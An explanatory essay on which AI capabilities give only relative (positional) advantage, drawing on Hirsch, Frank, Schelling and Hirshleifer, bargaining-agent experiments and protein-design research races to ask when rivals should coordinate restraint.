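# Which AI capabilities give only relative advantage, and what that means for coordination

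## Positional goods and why rivals overspend on them

Some artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities are positional, meaning that their value to the holder depends mainly on being ahead of rivals. Trading software that reacts slightly faster than everyone else's earns its owner money, but those earnings shrink as competitors catch up. An absolute capability keeps its value even when every rival has it. For example, a drug that works still cures patients no matter how many laboratories learn to find such drugs. This difference affects whether rivals should agree to limit their spending. If all of them spend on a positional capability, they may finish in the same order as before with less money, so all of them could gain from a limit. Economists developed this reasoning decades ago to explain spending on houses, job interviews and armies.

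The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term positional good in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it precisely. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his meaning from his examples, which include Old Master paintings, suburban land and leadership jobs. On this reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least without a drop in quality. Unlike washing machines, Rembrandts cannot be produced in greater numbers, and a company cannot satisfy forty people who want to lead it by making them all chief executive. So as a country grows richer, more people compete for roughly the same number of positional goods.

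According to Hirsch, as more people pursue a positional good, it grows crowded if access is open, as when a quiet suburb fills up and a newer suburb cuts it off from the countryside. If owners sell the good, its price rises. If employers decide who gets it, applicants spend more years in education to get jobs that their predecessors got with fewer. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's argument, compared the situation to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe for a better view and soon everyone does the same.

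Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, used the term differently. His positional goods are those whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. A stretch of beach is positional in Hirsch's sense because the coast is finite, even though a swimmer can enjoy the sea without comparing it to anything. Tailors can make as many interview suits as people will buy, but a suit is positional in Frank's sense because its value depends on what the other candidates wear. Most contests involve both kinds of good. As Tyssedal points out, people often compete on their relative standing in one thing, such as education, to win another that is in fixed supply, such as an attractive job. AI capabilities are mostly like the education or the suit. Rivals use them to compete for a contract, an election or a trade that only one side can win, so they care about relative standing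 whether or not they feel envy.

### Two choices about houses and holidays

In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), Frank described two choices. In the first, you can live in a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000 square feet, or in a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. He reported that most people choose the 3,000-square-foot house, giving up space to have a bigger house than others. In the second, you can have four weeks of holiday while others have six, or two weeks while others have one. Most people choose the four weeks, even though others get more. Frank concluded that housing is a positional good and holiday time a nonpositional one. He added that absolute and relative amounts matter for both, but that the relative amount matters more for housing than for holidays.

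"Most people" looks too strong. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany about choices of this type and let them answer that they had no preference. Only a minority chose the world in which they had less but ranked higher, whatever the item. The share was 32.8% for income and 25.3% for leisure, with housing wealth in between, so the order matches Frank's but the gap between housing and leisure is modest. The survey supports his explanation of why people choose this way, since respondents who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to pick the higher rank for income and housing wealth.

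In a 2004 lecture, *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank reported a comparison of 181 US school districts. With median income held constant, median house prices were about $38,000 higher for each one-point rise in the ratio of 95th-percentile to median family income. He argues that when the rich build bigger houses, the people just below them raise their standard for an acceptable house, and so on down the income scale. The correlation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Frank also gives the example of Danville, Indiana, where houses cost twice as much as in Mount Vernon, Illinois, although the median family earned $10,000 less. Danville is within commuting distance of Indianapolis, which may account for some of the difference.

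These measurements of taste matter little for rivals in a contest. Frank attributed positional arms races less to envy than to the fact that many important rewards depend on relative spending. A family that spends less on housing than others in its area ends up in a district with below-average schools, which is a concrete loss even if the parents don't envy their neighbours.

### Why each rival spends more

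Job interviews, another of Frank's examples, are a simple case of the trap. Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for one job, worth $10,000 more to each than the next best offer. If their suits are equally good, each has an even chance. A tailored suit costs an extra $1,000 and raises the wearer's chance to 70% if the other candidate wears an ordinary one. These figures are invented. Each cell gives the expected gain after paying for the suit.

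| | Ben wears an ordinary suit | Ben wears a tailored suit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana wears an ordinary suit** | Ana $5,000, Ben $5,000 | Ana $3,000, Ben $6,000 |
| **Ana wears a tailored suit** | Ana $6,000, Ben $3,000 | Ana $4,000, Ben $4,000 |

If Ben keeps his ordinary suit, Ana can expect $6,000 by buying and $5,000 by not buying. If Ben buys, she can expect $4,000 by buying and $3,000 by not buying. She does better by buying either way, and so does Ben. So both buy, and each again has an even chance but is $1,000 poorer than if neither had bought. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Even though Ana can see that she is wasting money, she has no reason to stop.

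Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) defines it by three conditions. Each side has one action it prefers whatever the other does, each wants the other to do the opposite, and the harm from the other's action outweighs the gain from one's own. In the table, buying a suit gains Ana $1,000, and Ben's suit costs her $2,000. That $2,000 is a positional externality, the loss that one rival's improvement imposes on the others by lowering their relative standing. Ben ignores it when deciding whether to buy a suit because the loss falls on Ana.

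The candidates' spending is also an example of rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture existing wealth instead of creating more. Their suits may affect who gets the job, but they don't create another one. A formal contest model lets the odds vary with every dollar spent, but the source of the waste is the same. The table leaves out the employer, who would gain from the contest if good suits were somehow a guide to good work. In that case, the waste would be smaller.

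With more than two rivals, some can benefit from restraint even if others refuse it. Schelling used k for the size of the smallest group whose members are better off holding back together while everyone else carries on. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to keep each one's share of the cost small, and can tolerate free riders. Whalers are in a worse position, because if enough crews hunt without limit, no number of restrained crews will benefit from their restraint. A contest for a single prize is closer to whaling, because a candidate who stops holding back reduces everyone else's chance of winning.

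### The condition for an arms race

Frank argued that rivals overspend when relative standing matters more in one use of resources than in another. In his example, two rival countries divide their budgets between weapons and domestic consumption. Consuming less than the rival may be painful, but a country with weaker forces could lose its independence, so each shifts money toward weapons and neither becomes safer. If relative standing mattered equally in both uses, Frank argued, the countries would still compare themselves but there would be no arms race. The pain of having less of everything else would exactly offset the appeal of having more weapons than the rival. States that care about relative gains in wealth as well as in arms come closer to that case.

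Households overspend on housing when their neighbours' spending on it hurts them more than their neighbours' spending on leisure does. Suppose each household gets 10 units of satisfaction from its last dollar, whether it spends that dollar on housing or leisure. Each dollar the neighbours add to housing takes 8 units away from the household, and each dollar they add to leisure takes away 2. A household that moves a dollar from housing to leisure on its own loses 10 units and gains 10, so it has no reason to move. If all households move a dollar together, each loses 10 units on housing but recovers 8 because the neighbours also spend less on it, and gains 10 from leisure but loses 2 because the neighbours have more leisure too. Each is 6 units better off. If the neighbours' effect were 8 units in both uses, each household would lose 2 units on housing and gain 2 from leisure, so coordinating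 would leave nobody better off.

An agreement to limit a contest therefore produces a gain only if the resources it frees go to something that keeps its value when rivals have it too, a condition the agreement's supporters can easily forget. Two firms that call off one race and put the savings into another that is just as positional have achieved nothing.

### Norms, rules and taxes

The best-known example of rivals who wanted a limit comes from ice hockey. In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury when a stick hit him in the head, and Schelling opened his paper with what players told *Newsweek* afterwards. One said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Don Awrey, shaken by seeing Green, said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling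 noted that he was still playing without one.

A column in the Taipei Times (2005) explains players' reluctance to wear helmets as a contest for relative advantage. A bareheaded player accepts a higher risk of injury to perhaps see and hear a little better, or intimidate opponents more. Once everyone follows, the advantage cancels out and the risk remains. The column adds that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, but it cites no particular ballot, so the *Newsweek* interviews are the firmer evidence. Those interviews also reveal other motives. The Chicago star Bobby Hull attributed the bare heads to vanity, and other players feared ridicule. A rule can itself remove these concerns. Schelling observed that a voluntary helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

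The mix of motives affects which remedy will work. Schelling distinguished between situations where a better set of choices lasts once everyone expects it and those that need coercion or an enforceable contract. Getting all players to switch to helmets at once is enough if they leave them off only because helmets look odd. But if playing without a helmet helps them win, someone has to stop them from taking it off again.

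Social norms are the mildest remedy. In the chapter *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (1998), Frank treated customs as informal limits on contests, including students' ostracism of "nerds", disapproval of showy consumption, and tacit agreements among news organisations not to dwell on lurid stories. Ana and Ben would both stay in ordinary suits if they minded the embarrassment of overdressing more than losing $1,000. But only disapproval enforces a norm, and Frank thought economic forces had already broken down many norms.

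A formal rule backs the limit with penalties. Frank's examples are random drug tests for athletes and fixed starting ages for kindergarten, which keep parents from holding children back to make them the oldest in the class. Enforcing a rule requires a way to catch violations, which is simple for a helmet requirement and harder for a steroid ban.

A tax lets rivals keep buying a positional good but makes it more expensive. Any tax above $1,000 on tailored suits would stop both candidates from buying them, so the government would collect nothing. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, Frank (2008) proposed a progressive consumption tax, whose rate rises with how much a household spends. He modeled it on the effluent charge, a fee that a factory pays on the pollution it discharges. In his 2004 lecture, Frank saw the advantage as flexibility, since a factory that would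 be ruined by cutting pollution can pay and keep operating, while those that can cut cheaply do so. But taxes need an authority that can collect from every rival, and rivals in different countries usually have no such authority.

These remedies are not good merely because the rivals want them. Schelling warned in a footnote that people caught in a prisoner's dilemma may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or conspirators organising a monopoly, in which case everyone else loses when they succeed in holding back. Frank argued that harm to others is necessary but not sufficient to justify a restriction, because the restriction also does harm and someone has to weigh one against the other.

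### The charge of selective use

Frank's critics have mostly objected to how he applies the argument. In *Assume the Positional*, Kashdan and Klein (2006) agreed that the scarcity of positional goods is real but argued that various mechanisms already reduce the waste. They added that Frank's case for taxation requires leisure and government activity to be much less positional than the things he wants to tax, an assumption they doubted.

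Friedman (2010), in *Following Arguments Where They Lead*, applied the argument to schooling. If a Harvard degree pays off mostly at the expense of people who lack one, schooling imposes a negative externality, and the standard remedy is to tax it. Governments instead subsidise it on an enormous scale. Friedman asked Frank whether he would abolish the subsidies and tax schooling, and reported that Frank never answered. In *Against Makeup?*, the economist Robin Hanson cited survey evidence that sport seems especially positional, education at least as positional as income, and personal beauty among the most positional goods. He argued that a consistent follower of Frank should therefore be ready to tax makeup heavily. Hanson allowed that side benefits might justify subsidising sport and education, but he saw none large enough to spare makeup from the tax.

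Frank's best-known defence of taxing positional spending answers a different complaint, that the tax gives official approval to envy. He replied that such a tax no more endorses envy than an effluent fee endorses pollution. He is right, since Ana loses $2,000 when Ben buys his suit even if she wishes him well. But his reply does not address which activities to tax. In the same paper, Frank treats school quality as relative when he explains why families overspend on houses, then lists better public education among the nonpositional goods that the money could have bought.

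Both descriptions can be true. A well-taught child reads better however well other children read, but a selective employer still hires whoever reads best. "Education" is too broad a category for one label, and the same will be true of "persuasion" and "cybersecurity". When pushed, Frank does make finer distinctions: he placed health and safety among the least positional of all demands in an exchange that Friedman published as *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply*. The critics' objection doesn't invalidate the payoff table, but it does mean that anyone who proposes a limit should apply the same test to the activities they admire as to the ones they want to reduce.

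## How to test whether a capability's value is relative

Frank's critics wanted him to judge every activity by the same test. For AI capabilities, a test of that kind can run in five steps:

1. Name the use, not the model. Haggling over second-hand goods is a use. A language model is a tool with thousands of uses.
2. Name the rivals and the prize they are competing for.
3. Name the outsiders, the people whom the contest affects although they are not competing in it, such as customers, voters or patients.
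4. Suppose that every rival improves by the same amount, and ask which of them is better off. This is the equal-increase test.
5. Ask separately what the outsiders gain or lose.

If Ana and Ben are competing for a job and both get better suits, each still has an even chance of getting it, so the suits are positional. If both learn to cook, both eat better, and neither's benefit depends on how well the other cooks. Many AI uses fall between these two cases, so it helps to measure how positional a use is.

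### The positional share

Suppose a party's payoff from a contest is

αA(own) − βA(rival)

where A(own) is the party's capability at the named use and A(rival) is its rival's. Each point of its own capability is worth α to the party, and each point of the rival's costs it β. The positional share is β/α. If both sides improve by 10 points, each gains 10 × (α − β). The table sets α at 1, and the last column supposes that the improvement costs each side 6.

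| β | Positional share | Each side's gain when both improve by 10 | The same gain after paying 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | −3 | −9 |

A side that improves while its rival stands still gains 10, or 4 after paying the cost of 6, whatever β is. So both sides have a reason to pay, and β only affects how they fare once both have done it. At β = 0.5, half of the capability's value survives when the rival has it too, but both sides still end up worse off because each pays 6 for a gain of 5.

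The earlier examples fit the same scale. A tailored suit was worth $2,000 to Ana, before subtracting its price, and Ben's suit left her $2,000 worse off, so the share is 1. In the household example, the share was 0.8 for housing and 0.2 for leisure.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses this payoff for two competing economies, with α fixed at 1 and β renamed ψ, the "rivalry coefficient". In the paper, a country that pauses while its opponent races ahead becomes less secure if ψ is above zero. But the country would have a reason to keep racing even if ψ were zero, since its own capability still counts in full. The coefficient matters more for a joint pause. If both countries forgo 10 points of capability, each country's payoff falls by 10 × (1 − ψ), which is almost nothing when ψ is close to 1.

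### Estimates from bargaining agents

Real values of α and β are hard to find, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) allows a rough estimate for one use. Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for 69 employees in four parallel versions of the same market. In two of them, each person was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, using Opus to sell raised the price by an average of $2.68, and using it to buy lowered the price by $2.45. The median price was $12.

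For a seller, α is $2.68 and β is $2.45, so the positional share is 0.91. For a buyer, α is $2.45 and β is $2.68, so the share is 1.09. If both sides upgrade, the price rises by 23 cents, which is too small a change to support any conclusion. In terms of price, the better agent's advantage is almost purely positional.

Besides price, people care about how many deals they complete, and those with Opus agents completed about two more each. If the better agents found trades that nobody would otherwise have made, that part of their value is absolute, because a willing trade usually benefits both people, but it is positional if they only beat Haiku agents to the same buyers. Testing this would require comparing the total number of worthwhile trades in markets with better and worse agents, because comparing people within a mixed market can't show whether the extra deals were new.

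The two sides don't always have such similar stakes. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including cars and electronics. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, switching the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. Treating those ranges as α and β gives a positional share of about 0.17 for sellers and 5.7 for buyers. (In a pure dispute over price, the two shares are reciprocals because each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses.) If everyone in such a market upgraded, sellers would gain and buyers would lose, so only the buyers would want a limit. These ranges come from contests against one weak opponent, so the exact ratio isn't very reliable, but the gap is a reason not to assume that both sides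 face the same trade-off.

A more capable model may not get better results for its user. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining in supply chains, and buyers earned $3,349 per deal with the small, older GPT-4o-mini but $2,059 with GPT-5.2. The more capable models tended to split the profit more evenly. So A in the formula has to mean skill at getting what the user wants in the named use, and a model's general ability is a poor measure of that skill.

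### Win-lose contests

People often call contests like these zero-sum, which strictly means that the winner gains exactly as much as the loser loses. The philosopher Yvette Drissen disputes the label in *A Losing Game*, arguing that one person's gain of 5 may mean a loss of 1, or 10, for another. For instance, a rich family gets a little more prestige from a bigger house, while the rise in local prices may force a poorer family out of the neighbourhood. Drissen prefers to call such a contest win-lose, because one party's gain always means a loss for another, but the total can be above or below zero.

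This is a better description than "zero-sum" for anyone considering restraint. Calling a contest zero-sum assumes that the positional share is 1 before anyone has measured it. That assumption overstates the case for a limit when the loser loses little and understates it when the loser loses a lot.

Drissen also says that in a positional competition nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. That is true of rank, but the competitors can all be better off if they all spend less money pursuing it. Ana and Ben, for example, can both keep their $1,000, even though only one of them can be the favourite for the job.

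The distinction between moving wealth and destroying it also matters for coercion, which means using threats or force to get something from someone. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) worried that research on helping AI systems cooperate would also make them better at coercion, since both draw on skills such as understanding what the other party wants. But they argued that mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train hard and remain about equally matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up.

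They considered this argument strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive capabilities they appealed to deterrence instead, noting that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive toward each other. That is some evidence, but it comes from a single run of history. In the formula, destructive capabilities belong with the β = 1.3 case, where an equal increase leaves both sides worse off, and they cancel out only while nobody uses them.

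### When a small lead takes the whole prize

The formula also assumes that every point of capability is worth the same, which is often false. Drissen cites the philosopher Tammy Harel Ben Shahar's distinction between goods where the size of the gap matters and goods where only the ranking does. A house buyer who is slightly outspent can get a slightly worse house, but a job candidate who is slightly less qualified than the winner gets nothing, as does one who is far less qualified.

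Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expected small leads in AI performance to bring disproportionate benefits where value comes only from beating an opponent. Their examples were algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can exploit a tiny mispricing; court cases; and entertainment, where producers compete for a fixed amount of attention. They added that such markets can still grow as models improve, so even these contests need not be zero-sum.

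The equal-increase test still works when only rank matters, because equal increases don't change the order. The positional share is less reliable, because an extra point may be worth the whole prize to a party that is level with its rival and nothing to one that is far behind. Estimates of α and β should therefore use improvements of a realistic size, starting from the rivals' actual positions.

People can also overestimate the value of a small lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns the race to build AI that matches humans across the board, argues that very advanced AI might not give a country a decisive military advantage over rivals only slightly behind, even if it might over rivals with today's systems. This is especially likely if military strength continues to depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones.

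Rivals competing for rank may also disagree about whether to soften the competition. *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2026) models people who spend money or effort to gain a higher position. Softer competition, such as coarser grades or admission by lottery, leaves students better off on average when few people have exceptional ability. It leaves them worse off on average when a few superstars are far ahead of everyone else, because the superstars can reach the top with little money or effort and lose a lot if the school stops ranking them. A test that treats all rivals as identical would miss these differences.

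### Why the outsiders decide the matter

Suppose two supermarket chains each use AI to cut the cost of stocking shelves by $10 million a year. If competition is tight, each has to pass the savings on to keep its customers, and both make the same profit as before. The AI's value to the chains is only relative, but shoppers are $20 million a year better off. If the chains formed a cartel and agreed not to use the AI, they would avoid the cost of installing it, and shoppers would lose the $20 million.

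So a positional share of 1 is never enough to justify restraint. The same result appears whenever firms compete on price or quality and the gains go to customers, which is how competition is supposed to work. Dafoe and colleagues point out that two parties can have completely opposed interests, but once there is a third, two of them can usually find a way to cooperate, if only against the third. Their examples of cooperation that societies rightly forbid include price-fixing and students sharing answers in an exam. Antitrust law bans many agreements between competitors for this reason, which can be a problem for AI firms that want to agree on safety.

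| If every rival improves equally | Outsiders gain | Outsiders are unaffected | Outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivals gain** | Leave it alone | Leave it alone | Rivals won't hold back by choice, so any limit has to come from outside |
| **Rivals gain nothing or lose** | Restraint is probably a cartel | Candidate for mutual restraint | Stronger candidate |

How much outsiders gain matters, as well as whether they gain. If the chains spent $15 million a year on the software and shoppers saved only $1 million, the contest would make the country poorer. A promise by the chains to stop would still deserve suspicion, because they have a strong incentive to understate how much their customers benefit.

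### Knowing early and finding out

Information is the hardest to classify, because the same fact can have positional or absolute value depending on who learns it and when. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is learning early what everyone will soon know anyway, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding what would stay hidden unless someone looked for it, such as a law of physics or the properties of a new alloy.

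His example of foreknowledge is an economy with only corn. Each person expects to have 200 units next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad, and people can trade claims to the corn in advance. Suppose one trader secretly learns that the year will be good. She sells her claims to bad-year corn, which she alone knows to be worthless, for 40 units of today's corn, and uses those to buy claims to another 133 units of good-year corn. The news has made her much richer, entirely at other people's expense.

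Now suppose everyone gets the news at once. Nobody will buy bad-year claims any more, prices adjust, and everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway. As Hirshleifer put it, the community should pay nothing for the forecast. Foreknowledge therefore fails the equal-increase test, which means its value here is entirely relative.

The result changes if people can act on the news by producing something. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 more units next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will come in a good year or in a bad one. At the original prices, everyone prepares for a bad year, when corn will be scarce and valuable. If a public announcement says the year will be good, they all switch, and the community has more to eat. If only one person knows, nobody switches. Even she keeps investing in bad-year corn, because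 she can sell it in advance to people who don't know the year will be good.

Weather forecasting can give a relative or an absolute advantage, depending on who gets the forecast and when. PropertyCasualty360's *hedge funds paying up to 1m for weather modelers* (2025) reported that some funds make their scientists sign agreements not to publish their findings, though others see an advantage in sharing basic research. A better storm forecast that stays inside a fund mostly moves money from other traders to that fund. The same forecast is an absolute capability if it is published in time for farmers to harvest early or for families to leave. Latency arbitrage, in which traders profit from prices that others are slow to update, relies on knowing something a tiny fraction of a second early, which leaves hardly any time for anyone to produce anything differently.

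Discovery usually passes the equal-increase test, because without it nobody would have the alloy. But Hirshleifer did not think this prevented overspending on research. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, spent years trying to enforce his patent when he might have profited by speculating on cotton prices and cotton-growing land. Such profits bear no fixed relation to an invention's usefulness, so they can lead to too much research or too little.

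Hirshleifer's other example was a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. An owner who expected to win $90 in bets would not pay for the race alone, but several owners, each sure of their own horse, might well share the cost. Overconfident rivals can overspend on discovery in the same way.

### Four common errors

One mistake is to classify a whole model rather than each of its uses. The sign is usually that two people give opposite answers, each with a good example, because one is thinking of protein design and the other of advertising. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) similarly argued that whether states should treat a technology as strategic is not built into the technology and depends partly on how easily it crosses borders. Fundamental medical research, for instance, ranks low as a strategic asset however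 useful it is, because its benefits spread to rival countries.

A positional capability looks absolute when the set of rivals is too narrow. If we counted only the sellers in Anthropic's market as rivals, upgrading all of their agents would seem to make each seller $2.68 better off per item, with no losers. The sign of this error is that everyone in the group gains although nobody has made anything new or cut any costs. In this case, the sellers' gains came from the buyers.

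Some analyses include only what one side takes from the other and omit the cost of repairs, extra guards and retaliation. Gains and losses then appear to sum to zero when the total is negative. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states afraid of being left behind would consider sabotaging their opponent's AI projects or even attacking them with missiles. When the estimate includes the damage from such attacks, an equal increase in capability can leave both sides much worse off than before.

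The last error is to consider only short-run effects, which tends to produce a classification that is right this year and wrong a few years later. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. A capability that hurts a rival today may soon be cheap enough for the rival to have too. The leader can stay ahead by developing something better, unless performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so almost no further lead is possible. Even secrets last only a limited time. Once Hirshleifer's corn trader has placed her bets, she has good reason to announce her forecast, because prices will then move in her favour. If she announces it early enough, other people can still change what they plant.

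## Medical discovery and the race to be first

Finding new medicines is the usual example of an absolute capability. Patients benefit no matter who finds a drug, and laboratories benefit from each other's progress because one team's published result can save another team months of work. But the laboratories can't all be first, and patents, scientific credit and market share reward the team that is first. Medical discovery therefore also gives a relative advantage, and the practical problem is how to limit that advantage without slowing discovery.

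### What the protein-design tests measured

In 2026 two AI companies published laboratory tests of an early step in drug discovery, the design of a small protein that binds to a chosen target in the body. A binder in the right place can block what the target does. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests. Two Claude models received the names of 16 targets, a computing budget and detailed written instructions, then worked for 24 to 48 hours with no human input on any design decision. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured binding. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and all but one of these targets had at least one binder. In a recent open competition to design binders for one of the targets, RBX1, 9 of 245 designs bound. Of Claude's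 90 designs for RBX1, 28 bound, and the best bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, reports that the models worked out the proteins' shapes by reasoning and writing code, whereas Anthropic's models had run specialised design software. OpenAI still used specialised software to supply the amino-acid sequences and pick the candidates to test. Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets, including 18 for one target and only one for another. The two companies used different sets of targets and different laboratories, so their success rates don't show which method is better.

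Both companies built on a competitor's work by using ESMFold2, a program for predicting protein structures that the research organisation Biohub had released openly a few months earlier. Biohub also designs binders, and Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports success rates of 36% to 88% for Biohub's small binders. Anthropic published its instructions, designs and binding results, including the failures, so other teams don't have to repeat those failures. The positional share for these teams may even be negative, meaning that a rival's progress leaves them better off.

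A binder is still far from being a medicine. Faisal points out that OpenAI published no data on how strongly its proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* found that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full US approval as of October 2026. It puts typical success rates for the three phases of human trials at about 70%, 33% and 25–30%, which together imply that only about 6% of drugs that enter trials pass all three. Most of the benefit to patients is therefore still to come, and most of the expense is in the trials.

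### Duplicated effort and business stealing

A patent gives its holder the exclusive right to sell an invention for a limited time, so a company that finishes second may earn nothing from years of research. In a hypothetical example, one company could find a drug in five years by spending $100 million. If a second company spent the same amount, the faster of the two would find it in four years. The patent is worth $500 million to whichever company gets it.

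| | One company searches | Two companies race |
|---|---|---|
| **Research spending** | $100 million | $200 million |
| **Companies' combined profit** | $400 million | $300 million |
| **Patients get the drug after** | 5 years | 4 years |

With an even chance of winning, the second company can expect $250 million from the patent, or $150 million after costs, so it joins the race. Its entry lowers the first company's expected profit by $250 million. Their combined profit falls by $100 million, which is what the second company spends duplicating the first company's search for the drug.

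The race is worth its cost if getting the drug a year earlier is worth more than $100 million to patients. In that case, an agreement to call it off would enrich the companies at the patients' expense. If the extra year is worth only $20 million to patients, the second team would do more good by working on another disease.

Business stealing is a different problem, in which a company's new product earns money by taking customers from a competitor. A company might develop a drug that works no better than one already on sale and still win half the market. Patients gain a second option and perhaps a lower price, but most of the company's revenue comes from sales its competitor has lost. The company therefore has a reason to spend far more on the drug than the benefit to patients is worth.

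### How much of company research is relative

A rival's research can take customers from a company but also give that company useful ideas, so the two effects are hard to separate. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates them for US companies by measuring how close companies are in technology, based on the fields they patent in, and in the product market, based on the industries they sell in. Many pairs are close in only one of these. IBM and Intel, for example, patented in similar fields but sold mostly different products, so each could learn from the other's research without losing many customers to it.

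A simple comparison could still mislead, because companies in a promising field may all spend more on research and do well without helping each other. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives. These changes made research cheaper for some companies than for others, for reasons unrelated to how promising their fields were.

They found that the spread of knowledge clearly outweighed business stealing. The return to society from company research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it. Society's return leaves out customers won from a rival, since the rival loses them, but includes the benefit to other companies that use the knowledge. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that knowledge spread about as much as it had in the 1980s, while the ratio of social to private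 returns had risen from about 3 to about 4.

To connect this result to the positional share, suppose a company's research earns it $10 million. Its rival loses $7 million in sales but gains $4 million from the ideas, a net loss of $3 million, so the share is 0.3. If the ideas were worth $9 million to the rival, it would come out $2 million ahead and the share would be −0.2. Bloom and colleagues report averages for the whole economy, so we can't tell from their results which case describes two companies working on the same drug. They also found that smaller firms produce lower social returns because these firms tend to work in technological niches, where fewer others can use what they learn.

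The averages are a strong argument against any general limit on research. If companies keep at most half of what their research is worth to society, they probably already do too little of it, and an agreement to do less would increase the shortfall.

### Races among structural biologists

University scientists compete mainly for credit. The best evidence on this competition comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Each project has one right answer, and scientists deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and objective measures of quality. It keeps each result hidden until about the time of publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these dates to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had worked out the same structure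 before either could see the other's.

Scientists lost less from being beaten to publication than they feared. The second team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, so it got 44% of the pair's total, and it was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who guessed on average that they had a 27% chance of being beaten between submission and publication and would lose 59% of their citations if it happened. In the archive data, the chance was about 3%. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of about 16% of citations using the scientists' guesses, but about 0.6% using the actual figures.

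Competition also lowered the quality of scientists' work on protein structures. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts available before work on it began. Compared with structures at the 10th percentile of predicted citations, those at the 90th were 60% more likely to be in a race, and teams finished them more than two months faster. But their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference. The proteins that other scientists most wanted to use therefore tended to get the most careless work.

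The result barely changed when Hill and Stein adjusted for the possibility that important proteins are harder to study. They also found a weaker link between a protein's promise and poor quality in the work of federally funded groups that had less reason to race. These groups' mission was to map a wide variety of proteins, and they published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks. None of these tests is decisive, but together they are strong evidence that racing itself lowered the quality.

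Later teams repaired most of the damage, but improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimated that these repairs had cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. In return, other scientists got a poorer structure about two months sooner. That might be worthwhile for a protein from a newly spreading virus, but it isn't for most other proteins.

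Some of the losers' effort wasn't wasted. Teams that lost while still working on a project took 1.4 years longer to deposit their results than teams that had already deposited when they lost. The slower teams used the extra time to add more structures and analyse what the protein does, and were more likely to use the winner's structure to help solve their own.

### Rules for the race

If two companies agreed not to look for the same drug, they would save the cost of one research team, but patients would wait longer and might never get a drug that only the second team would have found. Scientists who agreed to study fewer proteins would do similar harm. Rules about how researchers compete can remove some of the waste while leaving everyone free to do the research.

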